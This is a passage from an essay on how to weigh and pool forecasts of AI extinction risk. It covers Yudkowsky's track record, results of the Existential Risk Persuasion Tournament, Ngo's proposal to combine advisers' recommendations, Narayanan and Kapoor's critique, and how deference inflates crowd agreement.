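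Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He proposes correcting for this and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, but it isn't clear how large the correction should be. In one illustration he supposes that Yudkowsky's credences are twice as high as they should be, so that 90% becomes 45%. The same rule lowers 99% to 49.5%, while halving the log-odds, which is extremizing in reverse, lowers it only to 91%. Either rule could describe a correction for someone who is twice as confident as he should be. Choosing between them would require a long series of similar predictions with known outcomes, which Yudkowsky doesn't have.

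Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and having accurate credences are separate abilities. People in his community already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether it was 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example of a decision that depends on the answer. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the risk from AI is below 50%.

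Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, and that the higher number left out the chance that his own claims are too pessimistic, which he calls "miracles". At 95%, preventing the pandemic matters in one future out of 20, 500 times as many as at 99.99%. So even someone who trusts Yudkowsky completely may not know what number to adopt.

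Another participant thought that almost no one had been a better person than Yudkowsky to defer to on AI between about 2004 and 2014, and that he still belonged in the top ten afterward. But this person also found him overconfident, and advised readers to think "we're probably doomed" without adopting 99%. Somebody else mentioned Nate Soares, who then ran the institute Yudkowsky had helped found. Soares entered the field much later than Yudkowsky but gives about the same probability of doom for about the same reasons. Another commenter gave the obvious reply that Soares would hardly have become director if he had disagreed.

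### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that his main conclusion was under-supported. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the first arguments about it. Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's failed predictions at least cancelled out these advantages, but had done little to show it. In a second version, he would either defend that claim properly or present his examples only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky is.

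He would also explain where the examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than people believed. When he wrote, he used the cases that came to mind first. He would now add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it, because commenters had shown him a more favorable reading of Yudkowsky's writing.

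Despite what he withdrew, he still thinks that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also denies that Yudkowsky deserves extra deference for drawing so many people into AI safety. He argues that Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as accurate if he had never published and a magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. One reader disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky chose to publish those ideas because he thought they were important, and was right about that.

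Garfinkel's narrower claim seems correct. Several of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that he is overconfident, and a failed prediction of imminent extinction surely should affect how we treat another one. This is a good reason to put the risk below 99%, but a much weaker reason to think that other researchers' estimates are more accurate, because nobody has reviewed their old predictions in the same way.

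### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament everyone answers a fixed set of questions, so critics and admirers can't choose which forecasts to count. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.

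Participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and explanations over four stages. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments, accuracy on nearer events and good guesses about what other participants would forecast. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. For AI, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts.

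| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' odds of extinction by 2100 are about eight times the superforecasters'. Some doubts about extinction were practical. For example, teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

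Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They find this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about a distant future. It makes more sense if people mostly looked for evidence that they were right, and did so more freely when they faced no risk of an embarrassing result for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, which fits that explanation.

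Participants also had more ordinary explanations for why they barely changed their views. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week and he had forgotten the question by the time they arrived. A single forecast about pandemics had taken him about 90 minutes. Another said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread and would have preferred calls. The 2023 study used calls, and its participants barely changed their views either, so the format probably wasn't the main obstacle.

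It is also unclear how expert the experts were. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, but he noticed no one among them with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. Dropout may also matter. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who remained were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

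Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups. He couldn't find a good excuse for ignoring them, since the incentives seemed reasonable and both groups had given sensible answers to questions with plenty of historical data. He lowered his estimate to 20 to 25%, and would have lowered it further if he hadn't read McCluskey's account of why superforecasters doubted the danger, which included arguments he had heard before and thought were bad. So his trust in the forecasters depended partly on his own opinion of their reasons, as readers' trust in Yudkowsky had.

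### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and gave the main figures in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

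But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred.

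| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong for the same reason. If the four results amount to one surprise, a reader who began with equal trust in the two groups would now favor the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1, which is far too high.

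The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore be due to a general expectation that technology moves fast rather than special knowledge of AI.

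The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median beat about five-sixths of the participants. To do better than the median by trusting one forecaster, a person has to identify someone in the top sixth beforehand, and 38 questions is a small sample for doing that.

### Why accuracy on AI progress doesn't settle the risk

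The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-run estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Giving the accurate forecasters extra weight would therefore barely change the group's estimate of AI risk. If the most accurate quarter of participants had given much lower estimates than the rest, that would have been a reason to lower one's own.

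The superforecasters' error about the speed of AI is a weak reason for them to raise their extinction estimates. Most of their disagreement with the experts was about what advanced AI would do once it existed, and test scores from 2025 provide little evidence about that. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor, or would transform the world as much as if they could. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still about six times afterward.

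Alexander noticed a related pattern in the original forecasts. The two groups gave similar answers on questions with clear past data, such as how much the planet would warm, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI. Short-range questions mostly measure how well people use past data, so a forecaster can be excellent at them and have no special skill on questions without such data. The success of the no-change method makes this problem worse for AI, because someone who always expects the world to stay much as it is will build up an excellent record in ordinary years and then miss the change that matters most.

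Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to each of 30 unrelated events, another gives 0.4%, and 3% is right. There is still a 40% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be an even weaker test of extinction forecasts, favoring the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1.

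Studies of older long-range forecasts don't help much. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in 2019 and complained, in a passage niplav quotes, that the forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and had unclear or weak incentives to be accurate. Most of the forecasts also couldn't be compared with a simple baseline, so he couldn't tell whether the questions had been hard. Even Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed the tournament, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because results come slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones.

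*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* suggests that trusting people who are well calibrated in the short term is probably unavoidable to some extent, since most forecasters get few tries at long-range questions. That is reasonable when there is nothing better, but it doesn't produce a single estimate. In the summer of 2022 the forecasters on Metaculus put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 6%, roughly three times the estimate from the tournament's superforecasters, and a year later they put it at 15%. A commenter on the tournament's results listed several forecasters who had done especially well in Alexander's yearly contests, including Metaculus and a team called Samotsvety. Those whose views the commenter knew all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The sample is tiny, and the commenter admitted to sharing their opinion, but it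 is some evidence against the view that good forecasters in general regard the danger as negligible.

Track records are more useful for some parts of the question. Someone who wants to know how capable AI will be in 2030 has some reason to trust the tournament's experts over its superforecasters, and she will soon have more evidence, because some of the tournament's questions resolve that year. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. But a person who defers to others on whether powerful AI would lead to extinction still has to rely on her own opinion of their reasoning.

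Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. The organizers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of the money and the researchers, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

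## The case for combining recommendations instead of probabilities

For people who disagree as deeply as the tournament's superforecasters and experts did, Ngo proposes asking each side what to do and looking for a plan they can all accept, without working out a shared credence. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to do without a shared credence, but for a different reason. They think nobody has good enough grounds for any probability of AI extinction, so governments shouldn't act on a combination of several.

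### Ngo's procedure

Ngo's proposal is about worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs that each give answers to many questions without relying on the others. An ideology, a scientific theory and one researcher's outlook on AI all count. Ideally a person would merge the worldviews she takes seriously into a single one. When she lacks the time or knowledge for that, Ngo suggests that she treat each as an adviser and do three things:

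1. Estimate how useful each adviser's advice is.
2. Find out which decisions each adviser most wants to influence.
3. Combine their advice into one strategy, in which the more useful advisers get more influence and each gets it mainly where they care most.

He compares this to a parliament. Each adviser gets votes in proportion to their weight and divides them among the possible plans. A plan's chance of winning is its share of the votes.

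Ideally, an adviser's weight would depend on how well their past advice would have worked for someone in the decision-maker's position. Ngo uses accurate predictions only as a rough guide to that. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but may miss the one that matters most. A futurist might correctly predict that computing power will drive AI progress but also believe that individuals can't change the future, and so have no advice to give. Overconfidence matters less, because an adviser who gives 90% to something that deserves 50% may recommend the same research at either probability. Ngo expects the decision-maker's own worldview to keep a lot of influence, since she understands it well enough to apply it to her situation.

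Shah agreed that past advice would be the better guide, but thought it was extremely hard to judge. He gave it 7 out of 10 for how well it indicates future usefulness and 1 out of 10 for how easy it is to evaluate. He gave accuracy of beliefs 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's advice was easy to judge, because its main result was that people started working on AI alignment much earlier. Shah thought the effect was probably good, but he didn't know how many of those people would have started anyway, and he had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the subject because of Yudkowsky. If even this case is uncertain, most people will have to fall back on judging predictions.

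### The $455 plan

Ngo gave an example to show why averaging credences leads to bad decisions. Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did. Experts, whose view you trust as much as your own, think it has a 10% chance of working and would earn only $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. If you instead average the plan's expected value on each view, $900 on yours and $10 on theirs, you get $455. If the plan cost $400 to carry out, you would reject it under the first method and go ahead under the second.

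The example is a good warning, but it isn't an argument against pooled credences. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your whole view is right and a 50% chance that the experts' whole view is right. You then face three possible outcomes:

- a 45% chance that you are right and the plan earns $1,000
- a 5% chance that the experts are right and the plan earns $100
- a 50% chance that the plan earns nothing.

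The expected value is $450 + $5, which is again $455. The pooled credence of 50% that the plan will work is still correct, but it was a mistake to combine it with a payoff of $550. If the plan works, there is a 90% chance that your view was the right one, so the expected payoff in that case is $910, and half of that is $455.

The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is positive ($180) because the view with the higher probability also has the higher payoff. When the covariance is negative, averaging probabilities and payoffs separately makes a plan look too good. Ngo imagines one adviser who thinks you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another who thinks you would love it but have almost no chance of getting in. Separate averaging implies that you have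 a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, though neither adviser thinks you should put much effort into applying.

A funder could make the same mistake with AI risk. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 95% and thinks a grant would remove a ten-thousandth of it, while another puts it at 5% and thinks the grant would remove a tenth. The first expects the grant to reduce the risk by about 0.01 percentage points and the second by 0.5. If the funder averages the two risks and the two fractions separately, then multiplies the averages, she will expect a reduction of 2.5 points, five times the higher of the advisers' estimates. Ngo criticized people for a similar error when they adopt Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger but ignore his apparent view that extra money would do very little to reduce it.

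### Trammell's reply

Trammell first replied that people can benefit from acting on an unlikely possibility but still want to get its probability right. Startup founders, for instance, may benefit from overconfidence, but it still makes sense to call them overconfident. Ngo answered that no single probability is correct regardless of its use. He would ask what someone wants a probability for and then tell them which kind to use. He states all-things-considered credences only with a warning that they shouldn't guide action.

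Trammell then argued that the correlation in Ngo's example was ordinary. He described someone who sees the corner of an object sticking out of the ground and doesn't know whether it is a box of treasure or a huge boulder. Treasure would be easier to dig up and more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the object is treasure worth $1,000. The chance of getting it out is 80% if it is treasure and 5% if it is a boulder. Digging is then worth 10% × 80% × $1,000, or $80. Someone who multiplied the overall chance of success, 12.5%, by the object's average value, $100, would get only $12.50, but nobody takes this as a reason to stop using probabilities.

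Ngo responded that strong modesty leads to conclusions that conflict with common sense, and that people can avoid those conclusions by combining policies instead of credences. He compared one person's all-things-considered credences to the averaged beliefs of a group, which he thinks do little to help the group decide what to do.

Trammell is right about the example. Ngo has acknowledged that a more careful method of averaging avoids the problem, but he thinks people actually use the careless method. That may be true, since people often quote a pooled p(doom) without saying what each forecaster thinks anyone could do about the risk.

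### What bargaining adds

Ngo also objects to averaging expected values, for reasons the treasure example doesn't address. To average two advisers' expected values, you have to measure them in the same units, and there is no agreed way to do that if the advisers care about different things. Multiplying all of one adviser's values by 1,000 wouldn't change any choice that adviser makes alone, but it would let them determine nearly every joint choice. An adviser who believes in a tiny chance of an enormous benefit could dominate the average in the same way.

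One remedy is to rescale each adviser's values to the same average and spread. Ngo points out that the result depends on how you list the options. A weekend in Paris could be one option, or dozens if you list each train and flight separately.

Bargaining avoids comparing the advisers' scales of value because each adviser only has to rank plans on their own scale. An adviser with 1% of the weight might get 1% of the budget, however large the benefits they promise. Ngo thinks half a budget usually achieves much more than half of what the whole budget would, because each adviser funds the most important things first. For the same reason, he expects the exact weights to matter less than people think.

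Shah accepted dividing resources as a reasonable way to defer, but not the claim about weights. Changing an adviser's share from 10% to 20% doubles what that adviser can spend, and he saw no reason why the extra money should achieve so little. He also noted that the weights work much like credences. Someone who gives one adviser 80% of the votes has to be able to justify it, usually by saying that she thinks that adviser is more likely to be right.

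Another critic objected to Ngo's whole approach, arguing that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so they rarely conflict, and that when they do, people should study why each has worked in the past and where it might fail. Ngo agrees that this is better when someone can do it, but his proposal is for people who have to act before they can. He also admits that the advisers might threaten each other, and that to bargain well they would need to understand each other well, which is the work he was trying to avoid.

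### Whether to restrict open models

Suppose a legislator has to decide whether companies may publish the weights of their most powerful AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it. She trusts two advisers equally. Elena expects AI to become superintelligent soon and fears losing control of it. Daniel expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and worries more about a few companies or governments controlling it.

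The legislator might ask each of them to score four policies from 0 to 100. These scores are invented.

| Policy | Elena | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Ban publication | 100 | 0 |
| Allow publication | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 50 | 50 |
| Delay publication for safety tests and pay for better defenses | 60 | 80 |

Both prefer the delay to the coin toss, so they can agree on the delay without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Multiplying Elena's scores by 1,000 wouldn't change her preference. But if she thinks a delay is nearly useless because nobody can recall the weights once they are public, she might score it at 20. She would then prefer the coin toss, and the legislator would have to overrule one of them or leave an irreversible decision to chance.

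Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view similar to Daniel's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that compromise between the two worldviews is unlikely to work. Containing a superintelligence requires central control over AI, while protecting people from concentrated power often means making AI widely available, so a defense against one danger can worsen the other. They recommend cautiously allowing open models for now and being ready to change course.

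Their more recent essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), leaves some room for a delay. They say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare if it is done well. They also think open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction can achieve only a delay without very intrusive enforcement. If they are right, Elena has less to gain from a ban than she thinks, and an argument about enforcement might do more to settle the dispute than one about p(doom).

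Many other policies don't require any bargaining. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent after taking over AI research. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. But both sides wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a ban on AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that governments should watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret.

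This is good evidence that people can agree on policy without agreeing on probabilities. It is weaker evidence for bargaining, because neither side had to give up anything it cared about. Agreement wasn't enough to get the policies adopted. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the probabilities

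The original version of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability and rejects all three for AI extinction.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI in the same way, by counting extinct animal species, industrial revolutions or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

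A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ended civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. For AI, some forecasters assume that powerful AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is correct, it helps predict when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people will keep control of it.

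That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. Some participants imagined an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it deserves more trust than anyone else's. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because forecasters had done better than specialists in earlier research. The tournament's first results, published a year later, don't support that preference on questions about AI, since the experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did.

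They also argue that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better log score. If they were scored by squared error instead, it would take about a trillion.

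These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. Larger errors are easier to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events should expect about three of them to happen, and would look badly wrong when none did. So people can test forecasts of rare events if they have enough questions. The harder problem is that accuracy about other rare events may not carry over to AI.

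Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also inflate estimates. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad log score, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of her range. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 5.05%. This is her credence, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

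Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these estimates, but not to companies or researchers using them. They think a government that limits people's freedom by stopping them from publishing AI models must justify this with reasons that people who don't already share its beliefs could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason. They discuss only biases that would make the estimates too high, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They would support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

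The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the idea that governments can label some risks speculative and then give them a low priority. A reader of the 2024 essay made a similar point with an example he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a reliable source told us that aliens would arrive in 20 years, but nothing else about them. We would have no past cases or useful theory to guide us, but it would be foolish not to prepare.

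### Whether a decision needs a probability

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that every decision implies a probability. This is roughly true for someone who decides by comparing costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the rule would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The rule is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above *C*/(*rL*). If the rule costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, the threshold is 0.2%.

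The tournament's median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Both are above the 0.2% threshold, so a government that trusted either group would adopt the rule and wouldn't need to pool their estimates. If the rule cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, which lies between the two estimates. The government would then have to decide how much to trust each group, and a weighted mean would exceed the threshold only if the experts got more than about 62% of the weight. So pooling matters when the threshold falls within the range of credible estimates.

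Someone can also reject the rule without revealing any probability. She may think the state has no right to impose it, or that it wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor make both objections to many restrictions on AI, and they argue that limiting who can build powerful models might even increase the danger. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth. Its expected effect on the risk is zero, so no estimate of the risk would justify adopting it. The government should then find out what the rule would do, because a better p(doom) wouldn't help it decide.

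But Narayanan and Kapoor also have to guess. Several readers pointed out that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of risks Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies are meant to suit. The range matters because a policy that helps a little when the risk is 0.01% could be far too weak if it is 20%.

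The product manager also argued that numbers help people explain what would change their minds, and imagined someone who puts AI existential risk at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If this person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have caught the mistake.

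## How copied opinions get counted more than once

Anyone who pools estimates, weighs advisers or counts experts treats each person's opinion as separate evidence, but often it isn't, because people change their minds after hearing one another. Lewis, who wants nearly everyone to defer more, noticed this problem with his own proposal. In his oak tree example, Adam is 80% confident and Beatrice is 40% confident. Suppose Beatrice defers and moves to 60%, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie then looks at the tree himself, thinks 40%, averages that with the 80% and 60% he has heard, and also says 60%.

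A passerby who averages the three stated credences gets 67%, but the three independent impressions were 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. Adam's opinion gets two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third because it is also part of the other two stated credences. This is double counting, which means treating opinions that share a source as if each were separate evidence. Nobody in the example lied, and the passerby can't find the mistake from the three numbers alone.

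### How many independent people a crowd is worth

People can also make the same mistakes without copying, because they learned from the same books or looked at the same data. The correlation between their errors, *r*, reflects both causes. It is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group with correlated errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, that smaller number is the one Broomell and Budescu give in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*:

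*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each person's error can be split into a part that everyone shares and a private part. The shared part makes up a fraction *r* of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Averaging *n* people divides the private variance by *n* but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the variance of the average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times one person's. With 59 forecasters and a correlation *r* of 0.3, that is 0.3 + 0.7/59, or 0.312. The group's average is therefore about as accurate as the average of 1/0.312, or 3.2, independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters could never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part.

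The table shows what groups of three sizes are worth. The largest has as many people as answered the December 2024 survey.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 59 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising, since one more correlated expert usually adds very little. The result fits real forecasts well. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They estimated that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five economists' forecasts instead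 of using one cut the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Going from five economists to fifteen cut it by only another 3 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

These economists didn't necessarily copy each other. They all missed the collapse in growth at the start of the pandemic, and would have missed it even if they had worked completely independently. Other published correlations have a different problem. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its yearly page sales from the same five facts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, but two people's estimates also agree when both are right.

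So nobody can take the value of *r* for AI risk from another field, or measure it directly without a record of many outcomes. Still, *r* is unlikely to be near zero. Experts' errors tend to be correlated when the experts use the same data, have similar training and discuss their views openly, and all three are common among people who estimate AI risk.

AI systems may be a new shared source. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd, but this probably overstates the difference. An error here is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who say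 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if neither influenced the other. A fairer comparison would be with people who answered the same questions.

Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters began to follow the models after ChatGPT came out. On 179 questions that were open at the time, the crowd moved toward the models' answers, but no more than it would have by moving toward the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

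Correlation among other people's errors is a reason to give your own estimate more weight only if your errors don't share it. The safety researcher in the earlier example is at 90%, and her 99 peers average 18%. If the peers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and none with hers, the 99 estimates carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The best weighted average is then 35%, compared with 19% under equal weights. But if she has read the same essays as her peers, her errors may be as closely correlated with theirs as theirs are with each other. In that case equal weights are best, as Diebold and colleagues show, and the average is 19%.

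Copying also affects how firmly she should hold the 19%. One careful new study should hardly move her if the figure came from 100 independent readings of the evidence, but it should move her a lot if those 100 readings are worth only three independent ones.

### A crowd that follows its own average

The formula takes the correlation as given. A simple model shows how deference can create it among people who start with completely independent evidence. A hundred people estimate some quantity one after another. Each has a private observation, which is right on average and has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each also sees the average of all the earlier guesses. The first person reports only her own observation, and everyone after her reports

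guess = *D* × (crowd average) + (1 − *D*) × (private observation)

where *D* is the share of deference. After *n* people, the newest observation has gone into the crowd average with a weight of (1 − *D*)/*n*. At *D* = 0.9, the hundredth person's observation gets a thousandth of the weight, when an equal share would be a hundredth. The first person's observation still has 66% of the weight, and the other 99 people share the remaining 34%.

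| Share of deference | Independent observers the average is worth | Error of the average | Error of the 100th guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

At 0.9, the hundredth person's error is 0.60, compared with 1 if she had worked alone, so deferring helped her. But the average of the whole crowd is only as accurate as the average of 2.3 independent observers, and its error is more than six times what it would have been if nobody had deferred.

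Deference works best when other people don't defer. If the first 99 people all reported their own observations, the hundredth would do best by giving 99% of the weight to their average, which would cut her error to 0.10. Everyone who comes late has the same incentive to defer, but if they all do, there is no longer a good average to copy. When everyone gives 90% of the weight to the crowd average, someone who simply repeats that average does slightly worse than someone who mixes in a little of her own observation.

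For AI risk, let the quantity be the log-odds of catastrophe. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, but the first person badly misreads it and says 28%. If the later people's errors cancel out, the log-odds average of 100 people who defer at 0.9 will be about 16%, compared with 5.1% without deference. The average approaches 5% as more people join, but so slowly that halving the error takes about a thousand times as many people.

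The crowd also looks much more reliable than it is. At 0.9, the guesses have a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 1 for independent guesses. An analyst who assumed they were independent would divide 0.12 by the square root of 100 and report a standard error of 0.012. The average is off by about 0.66, more than fifty times as much.

### Information cascades

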